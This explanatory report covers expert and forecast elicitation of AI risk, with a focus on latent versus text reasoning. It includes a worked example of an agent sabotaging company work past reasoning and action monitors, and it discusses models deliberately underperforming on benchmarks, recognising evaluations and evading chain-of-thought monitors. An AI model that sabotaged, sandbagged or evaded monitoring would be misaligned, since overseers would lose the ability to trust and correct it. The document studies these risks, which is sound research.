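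Coherence checks can catch some bad numbers even if no outcome is ever observed. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 30% with latent reasoning and 10% with text, and these are the only two possibilities. Her overall risk then has to lie between 10% and 30%, however likely she thinks each architecture is to be adopted. If she has also put the overall risk at 8%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and an interviewer can ask her which. But someone who answers 0.001% or 99% to every question passes this check. Coherence checks can expose careless answers, but they can't show which of two careful experts is right when they disagree.

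An expert with a vague belief can report it more honestly as a range, such as "between 1% and 20%", than as a single number, which would imply more precision than the expert has. But the expert has no more feedback for setting the ends of the range than for setting a single number, and no single outcome could show that the range was wrong.

Comparing architectures avoids more of the problem. If an expert overstates the odds of disaster threefold for every kind of AI, the ratio of her estimates for AIs that reason in latent space and in text is still correct. The COVID-19 forecasters agreed on which policies would save the most lives while badly underestimating the deaths. Experiments can also inform part of the ratio, for example by measuring how often monitors catch sabotage by each kind of model. The comparison fails if an error affects only one design, as it might if an expert has read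 fifty stories about hidden reasoning going wrong and none about people ignoring readable reasoning. Some decisions also depend on the absolute risk, since a large benefit might justify doubling a risk of 0.01% but almost certainly wouldn't justify doubling a risk of 10%.

Refusing to give numbers can also do harm. In 1961 the American general David Gray helped review the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the review gave it a "fair chance" of success. He had meant odds of about three to one against, but the phrase sounded encouraging. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* reports that Gray believed his wording had contributed to the disaster, which numbers might have avoided. If President Kennedy had read "30%", he would have known what his advisers thought, though nobody can know whether he would have cancelled the invasion.

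In the debate over latent reasoning, words like "severe" and "could undermine oversight" can be misread in the same way. Replacing them with numbers makes an expert's opinion clearer but not better informed. It can also make the opinion look more precise than it is, since a reader may mistake a pooled risk of 13.7% for a measurement. Reporting it as "roughly one in seven" would make that mistake less likely.

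## What happened when these methods were used on AI risk?

Since 2025, researchers have applied structured elicitation to AI risk. One team built a numerical model of AI-assisted cyberattacks, another asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, and others tried replacing the experts with language models. None of these studies compared architectures. An organiser of such a comparison could use most of the same methods, but would run into many of the same problems.

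### Splitting an attack into steps

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues published a method for turning a scenario of harm into an expected yearly loss. Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity their categories allow 560 combinations, so they kept only a few, mostly realistic ones that had often happened before. For each scenario they calculate:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success per attempt × damage per success

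The chance of success is itself a product. A ransomware gang has to get into a network, spread through it and encrypt the files, and if any step fails, so does the attack. Each expert estimates each step on the supposition that the previous one succeeded:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

Modest help at every step can make a large difference overall. An attack with five steps succeeds 33% of the time if each step works 80% of the time, and 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. If the attacker can try two independent routes, such as phishing and a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For routes with chances of 30% and 20%, this is 44%.

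The team first uses past incidents to fill in the model for a world without useful AI, and a specialist reviews the numbers. To test whether a review would catch mistakes, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

The experts then estimate the effect of AI at about five levels of capability. Each level is defined by the hardest benchmark task that an imagined AI can reliably solve. A typical question is how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The answers give a rough curve relating benchmark results to risk, so the team can estimate a new model's risk without reconvening the panel.

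To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This amounts to a linear pool of the experts' total risks. Keeping each expert's answers together changes the result. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks with a 50% chance. They predict 1 and 50 successful attacks, an average of 25.5. Averaging each quantity first would give 55 attacks with a 30% chance of success, or 16.5 successful attacks.

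### How far apart the experts were

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each round asked every expert for 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at each of five capability levels. Each estimate needed a range and reasons, and there were two rounds.

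The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities. Their disagreement about these quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason may be that, unlike a number of attackers, a probability can't go above 100%.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Experts with low correlations were about as confident in unusual answers as in ordinary ones, but that doesn't prove overconfidence, because the unusual answers may have been right. Some answers do look like slips. One expert gave a figure only a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate at all five capability levels.

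Two panels can differ as much as two experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) calculate in *Scalable Delphi* that two human panels in an earlier study of malware development gave average answers 16.6 percentage points apart. If one panel had answered about text reasoning and the other about latent reasoning, the organisers could easily have mistaken that gap for an effect of the architecture.

### How architecture could enter the model

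The cyber risk models don't include the AI's architecture. The experts' estimates depend on benchmark results, so a text-reasoning model and a latent-reasoning model that solve the same tasks get the same risk estimate. That may be acceptable for cybercrime, where the danger comes mainly from what the AI can do for a criminal. But it would miss the main worry about latent reasoning, that an AI could form a harmful plan nobody can read.

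Murray and colleagues believe their method would also suit scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, although a no-AI baseline makes less sense there. An organiser could use a text-reasoning model as the baseline instead. Suppose an AI agent inside a company might sabotage its work, and an expert gives these invented estimates for one year:

| Step | Text reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
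| The agent forms a harmful plan | 2% | 2% |
| The monitor reading its reasoning misses the plan | 30% | 90% |
| The monitor watching its actions misses the sabotage | 20% | 25% |
| Staff fail to reverse the damage in time | 50% | 60% |
| All four happen | 0.06% | 0.27% |

Latent reasoning makes the harm 4.5 times as likely in this example. A factor of 3 comes from the monitor that reads the reasoning, 1.25 from the monitor that watches actions, and 1.2 from the staff, who find the damage harder to investigate. An expert who thinks nobody will read the reasoning anyway, as in the Hugging Face attack, would put 100% in both columns of the second row, which would lower the ratio to 1.5. Two experts who disagree about the total could use a table like this to find which step they disagree about.

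Because architecture affects three steps, the modeller has to treat it as a shared cause. In each simulated future, the computer would first select an architecture and then take every probability from that architecture's column. If the two designs are equally likely, the overall risk is 0.165%. Averaging the columns row by row before multiplying gives 0.149%, which is too low because it ignores that the safeguards tend to fail together. The method allows for such shared causes, but Murray and colleagues left them out of the cyber models for simplicity.

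Architecture could also affect how much to trust the benchmark results. If an AI model deliberately underperforms on tests, its scores understate the risk in every scenario, and Murray and colleagues expect the probability of this to outweigh every other quantity in their risk model. Latent reasoning might make deliberate underperformance harder to detect, which would increase the uncertainty about all nine cyber scenarios, including those in which the AI only helps a criminal.

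Asking about both architectures would double the ransomware questionnaire to 100 estimates per round. Organisers could shorten it by asking twice only about the steps that architecture is likely to affect.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, with 272 participants from 37 countries. It had three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, participants saw charts of the group's answers and the reasons others had given anonymously.

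For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for a world that carries on as usual and once for a world that makes practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if the world carries on as usual:

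| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical efforts to reduce them, five still had more than a 10% chance, and none fell below 5%.

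The order of the top five risks means little, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 and the confidence intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on the question, as overreliance on AI came twentieth by severity but eighth when participants named the three risks that concerned them most. Participants rated severity only for subjects they said they knew, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Two risks may therefore have different averages partly because different people rated them. A study of architectures could avoid this by having everyone rate both designs.

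The percentages are hard to compare with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold, and is also lower than a million deaths. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

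Changes in answers between rounds need careful interpretation because the survey filled in people's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easy to leave an answer as it was, so an unchanged answer could come from someone who had considered and rejected the other arguments, or from someone who had clicked past the question.

All 24 categories are kinds of risk, and several overlap. Someone worried about latent reasoning could count it under "lack of transparency", AI pursuing its own goals, or dangerous capabilities. Competition between developers is a separate category, but it would do much of its harm through the other risks. So the probabilities can't simply be added up, and nobody can work out from them how much of the danger the panel would attribute to a given architecture.

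The format would still work well for comparing architectures. An expert could divide 100 points among the same five levels, once for a world of text-reasoning models and once for a world of latent-reasoning models. The answers would show whether the expert expects latent reasoning to make moderate accidents more common or mainly to make a catastrophe more likely.

### Language models in place of experts

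Murray and colleagues say that one risk model can take each expert on a human panel up to a month of part-time work. Lorenz and Fritz got answers to the same ransomware questions from a simulated panel in about 11 minutes, for $11. Each simulated panel consists of five copies of one language model, each playing a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy acts as the mediator and summarises the first answers before a second round.

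Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on a number they could check, an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark. They hid the rate and had a panel estimate it in a single round from the other agents' results. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on three benchmarks. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

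Memory doesn't seem to explain this accuracy. When the models had to recall results from one of the benchmarks, Cybench, without seeing any others, their errors were about three to four times as large. But most of the accuracy depended on telling the models which agents they were assessing. The correlation between estimates and results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22 when the names of the agents and benchmark were removed. The test therefore mostly shows that language models contain information about how capable other language models are. That information is useful for estimating what an AI can do, but much less useful for estimating how often monitors fail or how many people would die.

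Next, they compared simulated panels with human ones. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were on average 5.0 points from those of one human panel, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. The ransomware panels agreed fairly well about probabilities but not about numbers of attacks. These are the panels' median estimates, after discussion, for the most capable AI:

| | No-AI baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
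|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (product) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough estimate, but it shows how quickly disagreements compound. Opus's total is 13 times the human total and 19 times GPT-5.1's. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both simulated panels mentioned the same limits, including law enforcement and a saturated market.

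The cyber study's own simulated panel used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%, and its estimate of total risk could be less than a tenth of theirs. Two models from the same company therefore erred in opposite directions on the same scenario, so organisers can't correct simulated experts with a standard adjustment.

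Simulated experts also supplied the estimates for the eight scenarios that the human panel didn't cover. Across all nine, the cyber study found that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven and lowered it in two. The decreases may partly result from the uncertainty ranges the models gave. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculates the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 attackers and a range from 0 to 100. Its mean is 23.3. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to between 8 and 16, the mean falls by almost half, to 12, even though the estimate of the most likely number of attackers has risen. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

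### A misread question and a panel that agreed too easily

One failure in Lorenz and Fritz's tests resembles the misread starfish question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated how AI would change the $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five members started instead from about $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated members started near $550,000.

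Discussion made the mistake worse in the Opus panel. Although the panel was anonymous, the one member who had read the question correctly saw that the others' answers were much lower, called itself an outlier, and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000.

The researchers found the cause in the longer reasoning that the Opus members had written before answering. The members' published reasons didn't mention the $165,000. This matters for comparing architectures because a panel of latent-reasoning models might have made the same mistake without leaving such a record, and the researchers would have had to find the cause by trial and error.

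The simulated specialists were also less varied than their job titles suggest. On the ransomware questions, two specialists played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The same specialist played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. Five roles played by one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. If we assume their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the five roles would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent experts under the formula for correlated experts. Using several models from different companies would help, although those models were trained on much of the same text.

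### When a model judges its own kind

A simulated panel on architectures would also face what Jackson and colleagues, in their report on a 2026 workshop of 22 experts, call "epistemic circularity", because the models making the estimates come from the same architectures as the models under assessment. A text-reasoning model asked about latent reasoning would be comparing its own design with a rival one, and a model with looped layers might be judging a more extreme version of itself.

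It isn't obvious which way this would bias the answer. A model might favour its own design, or it might repeat the most common view in its training data. Safety researchers have written a great deal about the dangers of neuralese, so several models could agree that it is dangerous because they were all trained on the same essays. Their agreement would then add little information beyond those essays. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models may increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their answers.

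Organisers could look for such biases by describing the two designs without their usual names, or by removing one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces change the estimate. They could also compare answers from models with different architectures. None of these checks would reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Success at ordinary forecasting wouldn't show that an AI system can estimate AI risk reliably either. ForecastBench, a public benchmark, compares AI systems with human forecasters, including superforecasters. Jackson and colleagues point out that such benchmarks haven't yet covered the specialised technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A model could beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be badly wrong about the danger of latent reasoning, as a human forecaster could.

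### Practitioners' doubts

The workshop's participants thought simulated experts were promising mainly because human experts are scarce and expensive. People who understand both the technology and the harm may be even rarer for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than a simulated one, even if the two are equally accurate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes turn to expert judgement because the available tests don't measure what a risk model needs. In the sabotage example, an experiment could measure how often a monitor misses a plan in each kind of reasoning. Some of the money for a large panel might be better spent on that experiment, leaving the experts to estimate the steps nobody can test.

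Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily improve it. A model with five quantities has 10 pairs that might depend on each other, and one with ten quantities has 45. Estimating so many relationships is impractical, so most current models treat the quantities as independent, even though an AI that is good at writing malware, for example, will probably also be good at avoiding detection. The participants doubted that complicated models are worth building with such sparse data. They also saw many current models as lower bounds on risk, since each covers only some of the ways harm could happen.

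The report proposes building several imperfect models with different assumptions and seeing where they agree. Two models might produce very different estimates of yearly damage but rank the same safeguards in the same order of usefulness. Agreement on the ranking could be enough to choose between architectures if both designs cost about the same. Otherwise the choice also depends on the size of the risk, on which the panels in these studies differed most.

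Some of these studies share authors. Murray helped write the workshop report and the risk model, and Fritz co-wrote the cyber study and the main test of simulated panels. They have been open about the weaknesses of their methods, but no independent team has yet repeated the full exercise.

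## How accurate have forecasts about architectures been?

Forecasters have a short record of predicting whether companies will adopt an architecture, a somewhat better record of predicting what it will be able to do, and almost no record of predicting how much harm it will cause. Experts' probabilities of harm are therefore the hardest to check, although they matter most for choosing an architecture.

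### Older judgements, and which ones people remember

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. They proved that such networks must become impractically large to do some tasks that look easy, such as telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece. They also judged, by intuition, that adding more layers wouldn't help. Many readers took the proofs and the guess together as a verdict on neural networks in general. The proofs still hold, but the guess was wrong, and today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

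Theorists have since proved limits for transformers too. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard transformer can't reliably keep track of a changing situation over an unlimited input in one pass through its layers, unless some widely held mathematical assumptions are false. This limit would have been a poor reason to forecast that transformers would soon be replaced, because a transformer that writes out T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple gates can. In both cases the theorem covered a restricted machine, and engineers got round it by removing the restriction.

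Researchers proposed many successors to the transformer before 2024, mostly to avoid the computation required by full attention, which compares every token with every other. Gwern, an independent writer, catalogued early attempts when GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Some mixed local with global attention, and others removed parts of the model or left them with random, untrained weights. In 2023 the developers of the Retentive Network called it "a successor to Transformer" in their paper's title.

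None of these designs replaced the transformer in leading models. Fichtl and colleagues judge that the first wave, including the Performer and the Linformer from 2020, can generally no longer compete even with newer alternatives. Yet some of the ideas survived as components. Kimi's Delta Attention, which a very large model now uses in most of its layers, is a refined form of the linear attention proposed in 2020. It would have been wrong to forecast that year either that linear attention would replace the transformer or that it would go unused.

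Examples like these make experts look worse than they are, because people remember bad failures like the guess in *Perceptrons* and mostly forget the researchers who correctly expected a promising design to fail. A fairer sample is forecasts that someone published in advance and graded whatever the result. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 such forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

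Only about four of the 69 forecasts concern architectures, and the report's team graded three of them as hits and one as partial. One clear success was the 2020 forecast that attention-based networks would expand from language to computer vision and achieve the best results there. The team also graded as a hit its 2021 forecast that a small hybrid model would match the best score on an image test with a tenth of the parameters. That grade looks generous, because the model scored 89.53% against 90.88% and had about a fifth of the parameters. None of the forecasts came with a probability, so there is no way to tell from them whether the team was well calibrated.

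### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known bet about architectures is between Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor when they made it. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most benchmark tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet for it and Rush bet against it.

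Rush explained his side in an episode of the CS224U podcast (2022). He was interested in S4, a state-space model that was doing well on several tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that almost nothing in the core design was different. He wanted to bet on a small laboratory coming up with something radically new.

Even so, he expected to lose. He said companies have to plan the training of very large models years ahead, so they avoid risky changes even if a better design exists. He also thought chipmakers would build hardware around the transformer, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He saw the bet as partly about how scientists behave.

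In May 2024 two users, will_aldred and elifland, posted a version of the question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. That October, the combined forecast from 13 people gave transformers a 72% chance. It was 90% from 16 forecasters at one point in 2025, and 98% from 19 late that year. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, were much less confident. The market price implied a 56% chance in August 2025 and had risen only to 64% by April 2026.

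Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb introduced earlier, gives a baseline for these numbers. The transformer dates from June 2017, about 9.55 years before the bet's deadline. Under the rule, the probability that the transformer will last until the deadline is its age in years on the day of the forecast divided by 9.55, which is about 77% in October 2024, 86% in August 2025 and 93% in April 2026. If Frankle wins, the rule will have been slightly more accurate than the first 13 people on Metaculus and much more accurate than Manifold's traders, though one result can't show that it is a good rule.

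Forecasters were also too cautious on two similar questions with earlier deadlines. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked whether designs derived from the transformer would still be the best for language in December 2025. The forecast was 85% from 61 forecasters in October 2024 and later reached 94% from 66. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the price was 68% in December 2024 and 97% a year later.

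Transformers seem to have remained the leading architecture. In October 2025, Fichtl and colleagues found no model known to use an alternative design in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers. But the forecasting questions about whether transformers would keep their lead are nearly the same, so a forecaster who got them all right has shown good judgement on only one issue.

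### When a hybrid counts as a transformer

The gap between 98% on Metaculus and 64% on Manifold is too large to explain by a few months' difference in timing. Manifold's traders may not have wanted to tie up play money until 2027. They may also have worried about what "Transformer-like" means. One trader said Rush had told him that mixtures of experts count as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, and got no ruling from either of the two men.

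The missing ruling mattered little in 2022, when few strong models were hybrids, but it matters more now. By 13 May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues had found hybrids in the top 5 of the Arena's web-development leaderboard and the top 20 of its text leaderboard. This doesn't clearly reverse their October result, because the hybrids they name, such as DeepSeek-V4 and Gemma-4-31b, mix full attention with forms of attention that take less compute. GPT-3 did something similar in 2020 and was generally called a transformer.

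Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is harder to classify. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes full attention at every fourth layer up to layer 92, and again at layer 93. If 93 is the last layer, only 24 layers use full attention and the other 69 use linear attention. K3 would then not be a pure transformer under the seed question suggested earlier, which set the threshold at half the layers. It would probably still count as a transformer under Manifold's question about 2026. Under that question, a model was a transformer if it was still recognisable as one with modifications, and something new only if it differed from transformers as much as they differ from the recurrent networks before them.

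Rush would probably lose even if he and Frankle agreed that K3 isn't Transformer-like, because the wager is about which kind of model leads on most benchmark tasks. Kimi (2026) reported at launch that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 came first outright in seven of the 35 test results Kimi published. Those are the developer's own results, and stronger closed models have come out since.

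In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, Frankle looks very likely to win. Rush's best remaining chance is a surprise about the secret designs of the closed models. GPT-6 Astra's reported looping wouldn't help him much, because a transformer that runs some of its layers more than once is still very similar to a standard transformer.

Fichtl and colleagues don't expect designs without any full attention to reach the frontier soon, but they see hybrids "catching up fast". Their comparison also shows how early results from small models could easily have led a forecaster to expect transformers to lose their lead. Among models with about a billion parameters, some alternatives beat well-known transformers on several tests. Among models with 14 to 70 billion, only hybrids remained in the comparison, and just one was competitive.

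### Markets on latent reasoning

Forecasts about latent reasoning are more relevant to the comparison of architectures, but harder to settle. After Meta published COCONUT, a Manifold user asked whether the best reasoning model would reason in latent space by January 2026. The market's probability was 18% in February 2025, 13% in October and 3% in December.

Traders in that market disagreed for technical reasons. One had replicated COCONUT and reported that it used fewer tokens, but that each extra step of latent reasoning greatly increased the compute needed for training. Another bet on "yes" after hearing a Google researcher decline to rule the method out. By January 2026, no leading model was publicly known to reason in latent space, so the low final price looks right.

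Markets with later deadlines gave much higher probabilities, but they don't all define the event in the same way:

| What has to happen | Deadline | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|
| The best model reuses the same weights on a hidden state before it answers | January 2027 | 39% (April 2026) |
| The same | January 2029 | 65% (April 2026) |
| One of the best few models can pass hidden states through its network any number of times without turning them into tokens | January 2027 | 38% (December 2025) |
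| The same | January 2030 | 87% (December 2025) |
| People can't follow the thinking of a leading model that millions use | End of 2030 | 70% (February 2026) |

The first two rows come from Manifold's follow-up to the January 2026 question. The next two come from Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, which had only seven traders. The last row comes from Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"?* That question depends on whether people can follow the model's reasoning, so garbled text might be enough for a "yes" even if the architecture doesn't change.

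GPT-6 Astra shows how much these definitions matter. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model used looped layers, which the creator of the first row's market had said would count. If the report is right, and Astra was the best model on the reasoning tests the creator relies on, the answer to that market's question is "yes".

The definition in the third row is stricter, because a hidden state must be able to pass through the loop any number of times. OpenAI puts Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which suggests that the number of loops is small and limited. If so, the answer under that definition would stay "no" based on Astra alone. The same model could therefore produce opposite answers to the two questions, even though their prices for January 2027 were almost identical, at 39% and 38%.

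In May 2026, traders gave 28% to a broader Manifold question, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, with a deadline at the end of the year. A major fusion of a transformer with other components could count, if the result was also significantly better than earlier models. The same hybrid could therefore count as "Transformer-like" in the wager and as a departure from the transformer in this question.

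### What secrecy does to the record

Someone still has to find out what architecture the model uses. Raschka was still writing about "architecture rumors" after Astra's release. The creator of the first market promises to use his best judgement, so his answer may depend on press reports and a few remarks by OpenAI staff. A forecaster who said 39% gets a Brier score of 0.37 if the creator decides "yes" and 0.15 if he decides "no".

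Secrecy can also make forecasts of no change look more accurate than they were. If a company uses latent reasoning and tells nobody, a market on whether companies use it will probably resolve "no", and sceptics will get credit for a wrong forecast. The stricter market also covers models that companies use only internally for real work, which outsiders are even less able to check. Secrecy likewise favours forecasts that transformers will remain dominant, because most people assume that a secret model is a transformer until they hear otherwise.

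A good record on questions like these therefore partly reflects success at predicting what companies will disclose. Redwood Research has proposed independent checks of opaque serial depth, which would make future forecasts easier to score.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Questions about ability are easier to settle, because anyone with access to a model can test it. The best record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest between experts and superforecasters. The Institute later reported how much probability each group had given to four AI results that had occurred by 2025:

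| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. The four errors are better treated as one large mistake, because generally underestimating how fast language models improve would produce all of them. If the four results were independent, the probability of getting all four would be one in 32,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and one in 500 according to the experts'.

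The mistake was specific to AI. The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions settled so far, and they expected too much progress on some climate technologies. This makes it less likely that the forecasters were cautious about all technologies.

None of the four questions named an architecture, but forecasters mentioned architecture in their reasons for a later forecast. In 2025, experts on the LEAP panel gave about a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the six Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that were still open. Panellists who doubted it argued that language models couldn't do this kind of work. Most respondents to the AAAI survey had similar doubts about whether current approaches could lead to AGI.

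It took about a year. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, which is half of one of the problems. In November, a proof produced with AI settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

A single forecast is little evidence of calibration, but the doubters' reason now looks worse than the probability they gave. They ruled out a whole family of designs as unable to produce mathematics at that level, and systems built on language models have now done so. The proofs don't show which factor the doubters overlooked, because the models of 2026 differ from those of 2025 in their training, the software around them and perhaps their architecture.

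These results are a good reason to distrust confident claims that an architecture can never do a particular task. They give less guidance on how latent reasoning compares with text reasoning, because a forecaster who underestimates progress may do so for both designs and still be right about which will be stronger.

### Forecasts of danger

Nobody has a track record of forecasting how much harm an architecture will cause. The closest thing to a test is whether a new architecture made a model harder to monitor, which is one step toward harm.

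Safety researchers had warned that hidden reasoning would weaken monitoring, and Astra at first seems to confirm this. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers ordinary conditions and tests in which the model was trying to evade its monitors, and includes an outside evaluation by UK AISI.

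The warning was about the architecture, though, and the cause of the decline is not public. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that two abilities can make a model harder to monitor. The first is reasoning without writing anything down, which improves with some changes of architecture but also when the underlying model gets better at predicting text. The second is controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. Any of these changes could have contributed to Astra's decline, and the study's summary doesn't show how much each one did.

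Astra should change experts' minds about looping only a little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an expert gives a 50% probability that looping makes models much harder to monitor. She thinks a decline in monitorability like Astra's was 80% likely if looping has this effect and 60% likely if it doesn't, since stronger models tend to be harder to monitor anyway. The decline multiplies her odds by 80/60, or about 1.33, which raises her probability to 57%. Her estimate might change much more if OpenAI published a comparison of two models that differed only in looping.

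A model that is harder to monitor is also not necessarily more harmful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. It saw no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside unrelated, ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. A forecaster who expected Astra to be harder to monitor and to behave worse would have been right about the monitoring but so far wrong about the behaviour, at least on OpenAI's own tests.

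Pachocki and his colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. Someone could check this forecast within a year or two, but they give no probability or date, and OpenAI would have to run the same tests on each new model for the results to be comparable. Even then, a further decline in monitorability would confirm the trend without showing how much of it comes from architecture.

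## How can a disagreement be traced to the beliefs behind it?

Two experts who disagree about the danger of latent reasoning may do so because they disagree about a narrower question, such as whether researchers will learn to read hidden states. If they find that question, they know what evidence to look for. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's view on the larger matter, or narrow the gap between two people. A question can have either effect without the other, so forecasters measure the two separately.

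### How far an answer would move one person

Suppose the larger question is whether AI will cause some specified harm. The possible crux, C, is that by 2030 an outside evaluator finds a leading model able to complete long sabotage tasks without any monitor noticing. A worried expert gives C a probability of 40%. She puts the risk of harm at 35% if C is true and 10% if it is false, so her overall risk is:

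0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%

Learning the answer would move her up by 15 points or down by 10. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, as they must for anyone whose credences are consistent. The measure therefore squares each change before averaging:

0.4 × 0.15² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.015

If she instead learned for certain whether the harm will happen, she would have a 20% chance of moving to 100% and an 80% chance of moving to 0%. Her expected squared change would be 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The expected squared change from learning C is 0.015, which is 9.4% of that. Forecasters call this kind of measure the value of information.

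An alarming event can score badly if it is unlikely. If she gave C only a one-in-a-thousand chance, its happening could transform her view, but she would expect to learn almost nothing from waiting to see whether it did.

### How far an answer would narrow a gap

A sceptic gives C a probability of only 10%. He puts the risk of harm at 30% if C is true and 2% if it is false, so his overall estimate is 4.8%, which is 15.2 points below the other expert's. If C turns out to be true, the other expert will put the risk at 35% and the sceptic at 30%, a gap of 5 points. If C turns out to be false, their estimates will be 10% and 2%, a gap of 8 points.

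The gap shrinks either way because about half of it comes from their different probabilities for C. If the sceptic accepted her 40% for C and changed nothing else, his overall risk would rise to 13.2%, closing 8.4 points of the 15.2-point gap. The rest comes from their different estimates of the risk with and without C.

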